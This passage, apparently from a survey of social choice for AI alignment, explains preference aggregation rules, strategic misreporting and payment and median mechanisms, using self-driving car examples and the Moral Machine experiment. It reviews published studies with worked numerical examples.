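These are worst cases, and standard optimisation software worked well on the warehouses. With ten people, estimating ranks from 500,000 random policies took up to two hours, and each rule then took less than ten minutes. Alamdari and colleagues expect to need better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions. They have not extended the method to continuous states, such as a car's position and speed.

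The previous section gave some results for five people who each cared about a different warehouse. A second experiment had ten people who each cared about a random set of warehouses. The table adds the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone does equally well. The geometric mean is higher when results are better and more equal.

| Rule | Gini index, five people | Gini index, ten people | Geometric mean, ten people |
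|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Maximin | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, α = 90% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The max-quantile method gave the most equal results. With ten people, the Borda count had a slightly higher geometric mean, but the difference could be due to chance. The plurality result matched one person's preferences perfectly and disregarded nearly everyone else's. Alamdari and colleagues did not include the veto core in these experiments, so they don't show how fair it is in practice.

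### Asking about one quality at a time

When majority preferences form a cycle, as with the three housemates and the vacuuming, a lottery can choose between the options. There is always a lottery, called a von Neumann winner, that wins at least half of all comparisons, on average, against any rival. Drawing one of the three vacuuming times at random is a von Neumann winner because it ties with each fixed time.

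The calculation assumes that people judge a mixture by averaging their judgements of its parts. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where this fails. One driving policy is comfortable and the other is fast, and 60 per cent of people prefer the comfortable one. If people averaged, no mixture could beat it. But a car that switches between the two does reasonably well on both comfort and speed, and a majority prefers it to either policy alone.

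One proposal is to ask people to compare policies separately on each criterion. The designer then sets a target, such as that at least 40 per cent of people should prefer the car's policy on comfort, and at least 40 per cent on speed, whichever rival it is compared with. The Blackwell winner, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, is the mixture of policies whose largest shortfall from the target against any rival is smallest.

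Suppose 80 per cent of people find the comfortable policy more comfortable, and 80 per cent find the fast one faster. Only 20 per cent then favour the comfortable policy on speed, which is 20 points below the target of 40 per cent. An even mixture of the two gets at least 35 per cent on both criteria against either policy, so it falls at most 5 points short. Every weighted sum of the criteria is equivalent to some target, but some targets are not equivalent to any weighted sum.

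For a user study, the researchers wrote five policies for a simulated car. Policy C was conservative, and policy E kept to the centre lane and moved ahead of other cars when it could. They showed 50 people animations of the car on an empty road, among cones and in traffic. The participants compared each pair of policies overall and on aggressiveness, predictability, speed, conservativeness and collision risk. C beat every other policy overall, so it was the von Neumann winner, and it also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried.

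The researchers chose two targets in advance, and each produced a Blackwell winner, a mixture that drew a new policy at random every 18 time steps. In a second round, 41 people compared these mixtures with the original policies. One mixture won only 29 per cent of the votes against C. The other, which used E 65 per cent of the time and C 31 per cent, beat C with 66 per cent of the votes. Bhatia and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for this win, but they tested two mixtures, and a standard correction for that would double it to 0.06.

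The winning mixture also only roughly tied with E, at 51 per cent. E had lost to C in the first round, but the second round didn't compare the two directly. The mixture may have won because mixing helps, or because the second group liked E more than the first group did.

The answers about safety are more worrying. The researchers had programmed policy D to be attracted to other cars and obstacles, yet participants split evenly on whether D or the slow policy A had the lower collision risk. They also split evenly when comparing D with E. People who have watched a few short animations may not be able to judge how dangerous a policy is.

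The same mathematics could apply to groups of people instead of criteria. A designer could require, for example, that at least 40 per cent of passengers and 40 per cent of cyclists favour the car's policy over any rival. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test this, and someone would still have to choose the percentages.

### Which behaviours should a society allow at all?

A regulator only needs to decide which ways of passing a cyclist are permissible, not which is best. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) calls this collective consent. Each person ranks the options and marks which ones they find acceptable. The result can be all, some or none of the options. The paper gives three reasons for refusing an option. This example applies them to the cyclist table, counting ratings of 5 or more as acceptable.

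An option may have too little support to be allowed. For example, if an option needs acceptance from at least half the people, and one person out of three accepts waiting while two accept the close pass, then waiting is ruled out and the close pass is allowed.

An option may also harm a minority too much. In the disapproval veto core, a group blocks an option if all its members find it unacceptable and agree that more than a certain share of the options are better. That share is 1 minus the group's share of the population. The cyclist is a third of the people, so the threshold is two thirds. The cyclist prefers three quarters of the options to the close pass and can therefore block it alone. In the same way, the passenger can block pulling over and the following driver can block waiting, so only the wide pass remains.

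Finally, if everyone accepts some option, society shouldn't allow one that somebody rejects. This principle also helps when engineers list three close passes instead of one. The cyclist still can't block the 1.0-metre and 1.1-metre versions, but everyone accepts the wide pass, so it is the only option allowed. When no option is acceptable to everyone, Dong and colleagues use the disapproval Smith set. It keeps the options that can reach every other option through a chain of majority wins or ties, and it counts an acceptable option as better than an unacceptable one.

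No single principle is enough. If all three people found the wide pass unacceptable, the disapproval veto core would still allow it, because no group agrees on enough better options. Dong and colleagues therefore propose the approval-weighted veto core, which compares the size of a group with the number of people who accept the option:

group size / number who accept the option > 1 − share of options the group prefers

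If more people reject an option than accept it, those who reject it can always block it. Small minorities have only slightly more power than under the proportional rule. Ten people out of 100 can be sure of excluding 11 per cent of the options, instead of 10 per cent.

If everyone rejected the wide pass, this rule would allow none of the four options. Unlike a review board, which can turn down every proposal, a car behind a cyclist has to take some action.

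Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets, including elections, priorities for kidney transplants and judgements of AI-written answers. A simple majority threshold often failed to protect minorities. In 37 of 60 votes on kidney transplants and 50 of 319 on AI answers, it allowed an option that some group could have blocked using only part of its proportional veto.

One set came from the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents. In each of 60 simulated votes, 137 countries judged 100 randomly generated policies. The disapproval veto core always allowed at least one policy that fewer than half the countries accepted. In a typical vote, 28 per cent of countries accepted the least popular policy it allowed, compared with 61 per cent for the least popular policy allowed by the approval-weighted version. Adding the disapproval Smith set left only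 policies that every country accepted, and there was at least one such policy in each of the 60 votes.

That agreement is weaker evidence about people's preferences than it seems. The researchers fitted one Bradley–Terry model to each country's answers, so minorities within a country had no vote of their own. Nobody had marked any policy as acceptable either, so in half of the votes the researchers assumed that a country accepts the 20, 30 or 40 per cent of policies that its model scores highest.

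They also assume that people answer honestly. Only people who reject an option can help block it, so a cyclist who could tolerate close passes has a reason to call them unacceptable.

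## Can people gain by misreporting what they want?

If the car behind the cyclist adds up people's ratings, it makes the close pass, which gets 21 points to the wide pass's 17. The cyclist really rates the close pass 1 and the wide pass 6, but could report 0 and 10 instead. The totals would then be 20 and 21, so the car would make the wide pass, which the cyclist prefers.

Changing the rule doesn't prevent this. Maximin and the Nash product pick the wide pass if everyone is honest, but the passenger can report 0 for everything except the close pass. Every other option then has a lowest rating of 0 and a product of 0, so both rules pick the close pass and the passenger gets 10 instead of 6. If everybody exaggerates like this, the ratings no longer show how much anyone cares.

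People can also gain by misstating their rankings. In the earlier example of pooled comparisons, 60 per cent of passengers liked the close pass best, but the wide pass had the highest fitted reward, by 0.80 to 0.60. If those passengers keep the close pass first but reverse the order of the other three options, the wide pass moves to last place in their rankings and its score falls to 0.40. Neither of the other two options scores above 0.53, so the close pass wins. Only moving the wide pass to last place would backfire, because pulling over would then win with 0.67.

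*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats collecting such answers as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people have no reason to lie.

### A game with several principals

Fickinger and colleagues call their model a multi-principal assistance game. One robot acts for several people, each with a private reward function. The robot tries to maximise a social welfare function of their true rewards, such as the sum, while each person tries to maximise their own reward. In an assistance game with one person, the person and the robot share a reward function, so the person has no reason to mislead the robot. Recent work on one-person games, such as *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), still assumes a shared reward. With several people, the robot's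 goal differs from each person's, which gives them a motive to mislead it.

Fickinger and colleagues study people who teach a robot by demonstration. Each person provides one trajectory, and the robot infers what they want and then acts. A method is straightforward if everyone has a demonstration that serves them at least as well as any other, whatever the other people do, so nobody has to guess what the others will show.

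The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that few methods are straightforward, even among those that involve chance. Applied to demonstrations, his theorem implies that a straightforward method must be duple, unilateral or a lottery over methods of these kinds. A duple method allows only two possible trajectories. For example, a car might choose only between the wide pass and the close pass, by majority vote. A unilateral method lets one person choose from a menu of trajectories or lotteries over them. A car that always does what its passenger wants uses a unilateral method.

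Neither kind suits a robot that should serve several people and has many possible actions. But the theorem assumes that people could have any preferences, that no money changes hands, and that people care about the demonstrations they give only because of how these affect the robot. Most proposed remedies drop one of these assumptions.

### Misleading a robot that learns by watching

A common way to learn from several demonstrators is to put all their trajectories together and look for the weights w that make them most probable. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to e^(w·φ), where φ is its list of features. Raising a feature's weight makes the demonstrations more probable if they contain more of that feature than the model predicts, and less probable if they contain less. At the best weights, the prediction therefore equals the average:

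expected features of the robot's behaviour = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_N) / N

This tells a dishonest demonstrator what to do. If φ* stands for the features of the behaviour that person i wants from the robot, person i should demonstrate

φᵢ = N × φ* − (sum of the other people's features)

Suppose two people teach a car how much room to leave cyclists, and the car averages the gaps they demonstrate. One wants 1 metre and the other wants 2 metres. If both are honest, the car learns a gap of 1.5 metres. If the second person instead demonstrates 3 metres while the first still demonstrates 1 metre, the car learns the 2 metres that the second person wants.

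There may be no real trajectory with the required features, so the demonstrator looks for the one whose features are closest in squared distance. Software can search over how often the demonstration takes each action in each state at each moment. The features are weighted sums of these frequencies, which are subject only to linear constraints, so this is a least-squares problem solvable in polynomial time. Computational difficulty therefore gives no protection against lying here, though researchers in voting theory had hoped that lies might be too hard to compute in practice.

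In an earlier version of their paper, Fickinger and colleagues tried the attack in a 5-by-6 grid world with two simulated people and three features. The dishonest person's true weights on the features were 0.9, 1 and 0. An honest demonstration served this person best when the other person cared only about the first feature, which they both liked, but the software found a distorted demonstration that served the dishonest person better when the other person cared only about the third.

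The attack requires knowing what the others will demonstrate, which is easier for housemates than for strangers, and it weakens quickly as the number of people grows. If 999 drivers show a gap of 1 metre, a driver who wants 2 metres would have to demonstrate a gap of 1,001 metres to bring the average to 2. Showing 4 metres instead of 2 would raise the average only from 1.001 to 1.003 metres. Even in a large fleet, though, a coordinated group might matter. In 2016, pranksters did something similar to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Within a day, their extreme messages had taught it to make racist remarks.

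### Making a lie costly

Fickinger and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations that matter to the people who give them. They call such methods collegial. Someone who demonstrates while doing their own work, for example, loses something by doing it badly. Each person then chooses the demonstration that maximises

β × (own reward from the demonstration) + (own reward from what the robot does afterwards)

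Here β is the weight the person gives to the demonstration's direct consequences, relative to the robot's later behaviour. If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, every method is straightforward when β > M. A dishonest demonstration gives the person at least 1 point less than an honest one, so they lose at least β after weighting, while changing the robot's behaviour can gain them at most M. Fickinger and colleagues define M as the highest reward for a single step, but the argument only works if M is the highest total for a whole trajectory, which could be 40 times as much over 40 steps.

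For rewards that are not whole numbers, the condition is β > M / γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. A person with a close second choice loses little by lying. In the overtaking table, the gap between the top two options is 4 points for the passenger and 1 point for the cyclist, and neither can gain more than 9 points from a lie. If each could demonstrate an option by living through it, a β above 2.25 would keep the passenger honest, but the cyclist might need a β of 9.

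People can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose three housemates vote on when a robot should vacuum, and the robot breaks ties at random. The first values morning at 0.5, afternoon at 0.4 and evening at 0.1. The second has voted for afternoon and the third for evening. If the first votes honestly for morning, the result is a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to them on average. If they vote for afternoon instead, afternoon wins and they get 0.4.

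Now suppose people vote by having the robot vacuum once at the time they choose, and this run counts as much as the final result, so β = 1. Honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the housemate votes honestly for morning.

With β = 0, a housemate can gain by lying whenever their second-best time is worth more than 1/3. With β = 1, they can gain only when twice the second-best value exceeds the best value plus 1/3. Among all sets of three rewards that add up to 1, the share for which lying can help falls from 1/3 to 1/9. These shares give every possible set equal weight, and real housemates may have close second choices more often than equal weighting implies.

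### How far this carries to driving

Everyday driving looks like a good source of demonstrations that are inconvenient to fake. A commuter who left very wide gaps to influence a carmaker's software would be late for work. But this works best for data from large fleets, where one person had little to gain by lying anyway.

When a few people teach their own car, β is probably small. It grows with the number of demonstrations and shrinks with the number of times the robot acts afterwards. If someone demonstrates 10 drives to a car that then drives them 500 times, and they care equally about every drive, β is 10 / 500 = 0.02. In Fickinger and colleagues' grid world, the dishonest person became honest only when β passed about 100. That threshold depends on the units of their simulation, but 0.02 is also far below the 1 in the vacuuming example.

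The proof also assumes that people want the same thing from the robot as from their own demonstration. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this in a driving simulator with a small, young sample of 15 students. The students drove a test track and, in a later session, rode as passengers with an aggressive driving style, a defensive one, another student's and, without knowing it, their own. They tended to prefer a style more defensive than their own, and mistakenly thought that the style they preferred was theirs.

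This remedy doesn't help cyclists, who can't demonstrate how a car should pass them. A demonstration also shows only a person's favourite option. Suppose two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The second option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it, just as nobody in the overtaking example would demonstrate the wide pass.

Fickinger and colleagues also designed a method that reveals more than each person's favourite action. The robot repeatedly lets each person choose an action, but carries it out only if that person has not chosen it before. People who prefer to get good things sooner therefore choose actions in order of preference. Earlier choices earn more points, and the robot then picks an action with probability proportional to its points. With M actions, the best possible total utility is at most a constant times √(M log M)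 times the method's expected total. However, the method has a 50% chance of stopping early and picking an action completely at random, which might be acceptable for scheduling vacuuming but hardly for deciding whether a car should overtake.

### Charging people for their influence

Economists' standard way round Gibbard's theorem is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. It picks the option with the highest total and charges each person for the loss they cause the others:

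payment = best total the others could have had − total the others actually get

Suppose one point in the overtaking table is worth one euro to everyone. If all three report honestly, the car makes the close pass and charges them as follows.

| Person | Best total for the other two | Their total under the close pass | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 18 (pull over) | 11 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 20 (close pass) | 20 | 0 |
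| Following driver | 12 (wait or wide pass) | 11 | 1 |

If the cyclist tells the lie from the start of this section, the car passes wide. The passenger and the following driver get 11 between them instead of 20, so the cyclist owes 9 euros for an outcome worth 6 to the cyclist. The cyclist ends up with −3 instead of 1.

In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025), people only have to compare pairs of options. The software uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each person's costs from their answers, then calculates the payments from those estimates. Because the estimates contain errors, people can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so asking four times as many questions roughly halves it.

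Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a simulated electricity market, where people's costs are at least partly financial. To fix the scale of people's rewards, they also assume that the software has an accurate measure of how consistently each person answers. Without one, the payments will be wrong. *Eco-driving Incentive Mechanisms for Mitigating Emissions in Urban Transportation* (2024) applies payments to driving, rewarding drivers for saving fuel in a way that leaves them no reason to misreport their private costs.

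Payments make honesty worthwhile, but they don't protect the cyclist, who gets a close pass and no compensation. The 8 euros can't simply go to the cyclist, because the cyclist could then claim to like pulling over even more and raise the passenger's payment from 7 to 8 without changing what the car does.

Payments also favour people who can afford them. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of New York's congestion charge. The economist William Vickrey conceived the idea in 1952, but Manhattan introduced a charge only in 2025, after decades of protest, and set the peak toll at 9 dollars instead of the planned 15.

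One proposal is a currency that nobody can buy. Each driver gets karma tokens and bids some of them for a place in a motorway's priority lanes. The winners pay in tokens, which the system shares out again at the end of the day. A driver who overstates the urgency of one trip has fewer tokens for the next. In a simulation of car charging, *Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma* (2026) found that urgent users waited far less with tokens than when the charger served the earliest deadline first, though the average wait was longer.

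Three housemates could share a robot this way, because they will want it again tomorrow. A cyclist and a passenger may never meet again, so they would need a scheme that covers the whole city. Even then, the cyclist would have to spend tokens to get the car to pass safely.

### Taking the median

If people's preferences are limited to certain patterns, a voting rule can remove the incentive to lie without using payments. The previous section's median rule does this for single-peaked preferences. The median gap there was 1 metre, and it stays at 1 metre even if the cyclist, who wants 2, claims to want 10. If the rule used the average instead, the cyclist would gain by exaggerating.

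Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the idea to learned reward functions. They show that one dishonest person can make the policy from an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody. They prove that, unless preferences are restricted, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total for k people. Suppose each of three housemates has a favourite option that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth 0.9 to everyone. A method that follows one housemate gets a total of 1 instead of the compromise's 2.7.

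One proposed method learns each person's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature, with some caution about uncertain estimates. It is nearly strategy-proof if the machine can set every feature independently. The best policy then makes each feature as large as possible if its median weight is positive, and as small as possible if it is negative. Each person is in effect voting for or against each feature, so exaggerating a weight doesn't give them more influence.

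Cars rarely meet this condition. Leaving a wide gap often means waiting for the opposite lane to clear, so the car can't choose gap and delay separately. The size of the weights then matters as well as their sign, and the guarantee no longer applies. The median also ignores how strongly someone feels. If two people give the gap a weight of 1 and the cyclist gives it 8, the car uses 1.

### Drawing one person at random

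A random dictatorship draws one person by lot and does what that person wants. It is strategy-proof, meaning nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then an honest report gets them their favourite outcome. Elokda and colleagues cite a theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980. It shows that with three or more possible outcomes, no limits on people's rewards and no money, every strategy-proof rule that always picks a Pareto optimal outcome is a random dictatorship.

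In the overtaking example, the car would make the close pass two times out of three and otherwise wait behind the cyclist. The cyclist would get 4 points on average. The car would never make the wide pass, which all three find acceptable, and the people around it couldn't predict what it was about to do.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a random dictatorship loses compared with maximising the sum of people's rewards. They counted rewards as gains over choosing at random, and estimated each person's weights from real choices. The loss was 16 per cent for choices about who should get a kidney and 42 per cent for the Moral Machine survey of self-driving car accidents. The loss was larger where majorities were narrower.

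In theory, the loss from using a random dictator has no limit. If nine people each gain 1 point from a close pass and a tenth loses 100, a random dictator chooses the close pass nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in their data. But the people in the kidney and Moral Machine surveys were judging what should happen to others, whereas a cyclist has far more at stake in a close pass than the people in the cars.

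Wojtowicz and colleagues also found a larger family of strategy-proof rules for people whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. The machine faces a series of choices between two options, and a separate vote settles each one, so every vote is duple in Gibbard's sense. Ordinary pooled training belongs to this family if people answer without errors and the machine later faces the same kinds of choices as in training. Their machine chooses between two options at random, with probabilities that depend on the difference in the options' learned rewards. A car's planner, however, usually compares many trajectories and drives the one with the highest reward, so the 60 per cent of passengers in the earlier example would still gain by lying.

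## What happened when the moral judgments of 1.3 million people were combined for cars?

The voting rules in the last two sections need people's preferences as input, and millions of people have given theirs for one kind of driving decision. The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues put the number of participants at over 2.3 million.

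Each dilemma shows a car whose brakes have failed. Staying on course kills one group of one to five characters, and swerving kills another. The characters come from a list of 20, which includes girls, elderly men, doctors, homeless people and dogs. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 cover six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: more or fewer characters, young or old, human or pet, male or female, fit or overweight, and high or low social status. The site also randomly varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

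This random variation let the researchers measure each factor separately. For age, they took the chance that visitors spared the young characters, averaged over everything else in the scene, and subtracted the same chance for the old ones. The difference was 0.49, so visitors spared the young about three times in four. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and young over old. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, but less strongly.

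Nearly 493,000 visitors filled in an optional survey about themselves. Their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to their moral judgments, and none of these traits reversed a preference.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, where respondents also cared less about sparing humans over pets.

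*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the website's scores for four countries. In each row, 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 is the strongest.

| Preference for sparing | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

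Japan's score of 0 means that its preference for saving more people was the weakest of all, not that its visitors were indifferent.

Some of the differences follow patterns in the wider society. People in individualistic cultures put more weight on the number of lives. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers. People in countries with more unequal incomes favoured high-status characters more strongly.

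These are correlations from a self-selected sample. Awad and colleagues describe their visitors as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who would buy driverless cars early, but warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

### From answers to a car's decision

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the website's data to build software that makes such choices. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. The software is for emergencies that have no technical solution and in which the law doesn't settle what the car should do.

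They describe each outcome by 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of each of the 20 character types, and the total number of characters. Each person gets a separate list of weights on these features, β, which they estimate from that person's answers with a Thurstone–Mosteller model. This model resembles Bradley–Terry but uses the normal distribution, or bell curve. The utility of an outcome x is a random draw from a bell curve centred on β·x, with a variance of ½, and the person picks the outcome with the higher draw. This gives

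P(person picks x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below t. If x scores 1 point more than z, the person picks x with probability 0.84.

A car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models' weights beforehand. The car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest-scoring one.

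An invented case with three voters and two features shows how this works. The car must kill either three adults or two children.

| Voter | Weight per adult killed | Weight per child killed | Score if three adults die | Score if two children die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Voter 3 | −2 | −1.5 | −6 | −3 |
| Average | −1.33 | −1.83 | −4 | −3.67 |

The average weights favour saving the three adults, although two of the three voters would save the children. Voter 3's preference is three times as strong as either of theirs, so it outweighs both combined. But in this model, as in the Bradley–Terry model, large weights may only mean that someone answers consistently, not that they care more.

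### Why every common voting rule accepts the same winner

Noothigattu and colleagues wanted the car's choice to count as the result of a vote, so they needed a voting rule. They treat the averaged model as an imaginary electorate. Each imaginary voter draws a utility for every outcome from the bell curves and ranks the outcomes by utility.

The outcome with the highest average score always wins this election, or ties for first place, under any rule that meets three conditions (Theorem 4.1). The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all outcomes alike, and never make an outcome do worse because some voters rank it higher. Plurality, the Borda count and many other common rules qualify.

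To see why, let A be the outcome with the highest score and B any other outcome. Because A's bell curve has the higher centre, any ranking with A above B is at least as common in the electorate as the same ranking with A and B swapped.

Now suppose a rule picks B but not A. Wherever more voters hold a ranking with A above B than hold its mirror image, we swap A and B in the surplus voters' rankings. This only moves B up and A down, so A must still lose. But the new electorate is the old one with the names A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats outcomes alike must now pick A. This is a contradiction, so no such rule can pick B without also picking A.

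Under the Borda count and some other rules, removing losing outcomes also leaves the winner unchanged here, because the outcome with the highest score keeps the highest score whatever else is on the list. The Borda count lacks this property in general, as an earlier section showed.

The theorem is correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because the imaginary voters all share the same average weights and differ only by chance. The voting rules agree about this electorate because averaging has already resolved the real disagreement. In the case of the three adults and two children, the first two voters would each save the children with probability 0.84 and the third almost never would, so 56 per cent of votes would be for saving the children. With only two outcomes, every common rule follows the majority, so they would all have contradicted the averaged model.

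### How accurate is the system?

Noothigattu and colleagues measured how often averaging changes the result. In 3,000 test dilemmas, they compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two matched in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent of those with ten, so conflicts like the one in the example seem uncommon in these data.

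Both sides of this comparison use the learned models, so it tests the averaging step and not whether the car does what people want. Fourteen answers per voter are too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 voters, 20 features and 30 answers per voter, the learned models produced the right group decision among five options only 74.6 per cent of the time, rising to 88.2 per cent with 100 answers per voter. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out over a million voters, which works for random errors but not for mistakes that many people share.

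A smaller project that used the same approach had better data. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, used it to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them answered as many as 100 questions, and the models built from their answers predicted about 90 per cent of their choices. These people knew the subject and had a stake in the result, whereas few visitors to the Moral Machine are likely to have seen a crash like the ones they judged.

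### What a minority loses

Averaging also affects how often a minority gets its way. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) works this out for a simple case with two groups. Everyone in a group has the same weights, all weight vectors have the same length, and the outcomes vary equally in every direction.

Suppose there are two features. A majority of 70 per cent cares only about the first, with weights (1, 0), and the minority cares only about the second, with weights (0, 1). The average weights are (0.7, 0.3). When one outcome is better on the first feature and the other is better on the second, the minority's preferred outcome wins only if its advantage on the second feature is more than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, times the other outcome's advantage on the first.

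The general formula uses angles between lists of weights, drawn as arrows:

minority's share of disputes = angle between average and majority / angle between minority and majority

Here the average points 23.2 degrees away from the majority's weights, and the two groups are 90 degrees apart. The minority makes up 30 per cent of the population and wins 23.2 / 90, or 26 per cent, of disputes. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of disagreement, measured as the angle between the groups divided by 180 degrees.

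| Angle between the groups | Choices on which they disagree | Disputes that a 30 per cent minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority loses most when the groups disagree most, because their weights then largely cancel out and what remains points the majority's way.

Feffer and colleagues then let each group misreport its weights. The majority can always choose a report that gives the average exactly the direction it wants. In the 90-degree case, it reports (0.90, −0.43), as if it disliked what the minority likes. The average becomes 0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1), or about (0.63, 0). The second feature now has no weight, so the majority wins every dispute.

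The minority can't improve on this by changing its own report, so the two reports form a pure equilibrium, a pair of definite reports from which neither group gains by departing alone. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute in every such equilibrium. One exists only if the angle between the groups is less than

180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

where α is the minority's share of the population. For a minority of 30 per cent, the limit is about 155 degrees, and for one of 45 per cent it is 125 degrees. Beyond the limit, whenever the majority corrects for the minority's report, the minority does better by pulling the average round from the other side. The majority then has to correct again, and the reports never settle.

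The Moral Machine's visitors had little reason to answer strategically, since no car was going to use their answers. If a manufacturer announced that its cars would follow such a survey, organised groups would have a reason to do so. Feffer and colleagues argue that the groups wouldn't need to coordinate, as long as each person knew the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average, though that is a lot for a member of the public to know.

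### Alternatives to averaging

Feffer and colleagues considered two of the previous section's remedies for lying. The first is for the car to use the median weight for each feature. With two groups, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority never wins, even when everyone is honest. The second is a random dictatorship, which follows one person drawn by lot and gives a 30 per cent minority its way in 30 per cent of disputes. They acknowledge the old objection that this leaves too much to chance for a momentous decision. They also recommend that people discuss such questions before voting on them, and a website visited by strangers does little to encourage discussion.

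Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, consider many decisions together. Under ordinary voting, a bloc of 51 per cent of voters that always agrees wins every decision. Their rules aim to give such a bloc about 51 per cent of the decisions and leave the rest to other voters.

An experiment in the 2025 version of the paper used Moral Machine answers to fit a model for each of 197 countries. In each of 100 rounds, every country's model voted for the outcome it ranked highest out of 100. A single model, trained for comparison on 100 answers from each country, made the same choice as a vote count in 84 per cent of rounds, so training on equal amounts of data from each country had not blended the countries' views in proportion. All five proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly, and the least satisfied quarter of countries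 did better under them.

Chandak and colleagues chose outcomes that the countries disagreed about, because outcomes drawn at random usually led to very similar preferences. In the votes on car policies that Dong and colleagues simulated in 2026 with the same data, a simple majority threshold never allowed a policy that some group of voters could have blocked with less than its proportional veto. So averaging probably does little harm to minorities in a typical Moral Machine dilemma, and more in the contested ones. But Chandak and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect minorities within a country, since each country had a single model.

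Proportional rules are also poorly suited to crashes. A department that hires one professor a year can make up for this year's choice next year. But if a car spares the passengers in one crash because the pedestrians' side won the last one, the people who die get nothing in return. Identical crashes could end differently, which would be hard to explain to a court or a family.

### Approving of a car and buying it

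Moral Machine visitors judge a crash as outside observers. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) instead asked US residents about cars they might own, using six online surveys run between June and November 2015.

In a survey of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in another survey, of 451 people, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

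A third group, of 259 people, imagined riding in the car with someone else, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative on board, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale. But their median likelihood of buying such a car was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protects its passengers at all costs. Another 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave the version that kills its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

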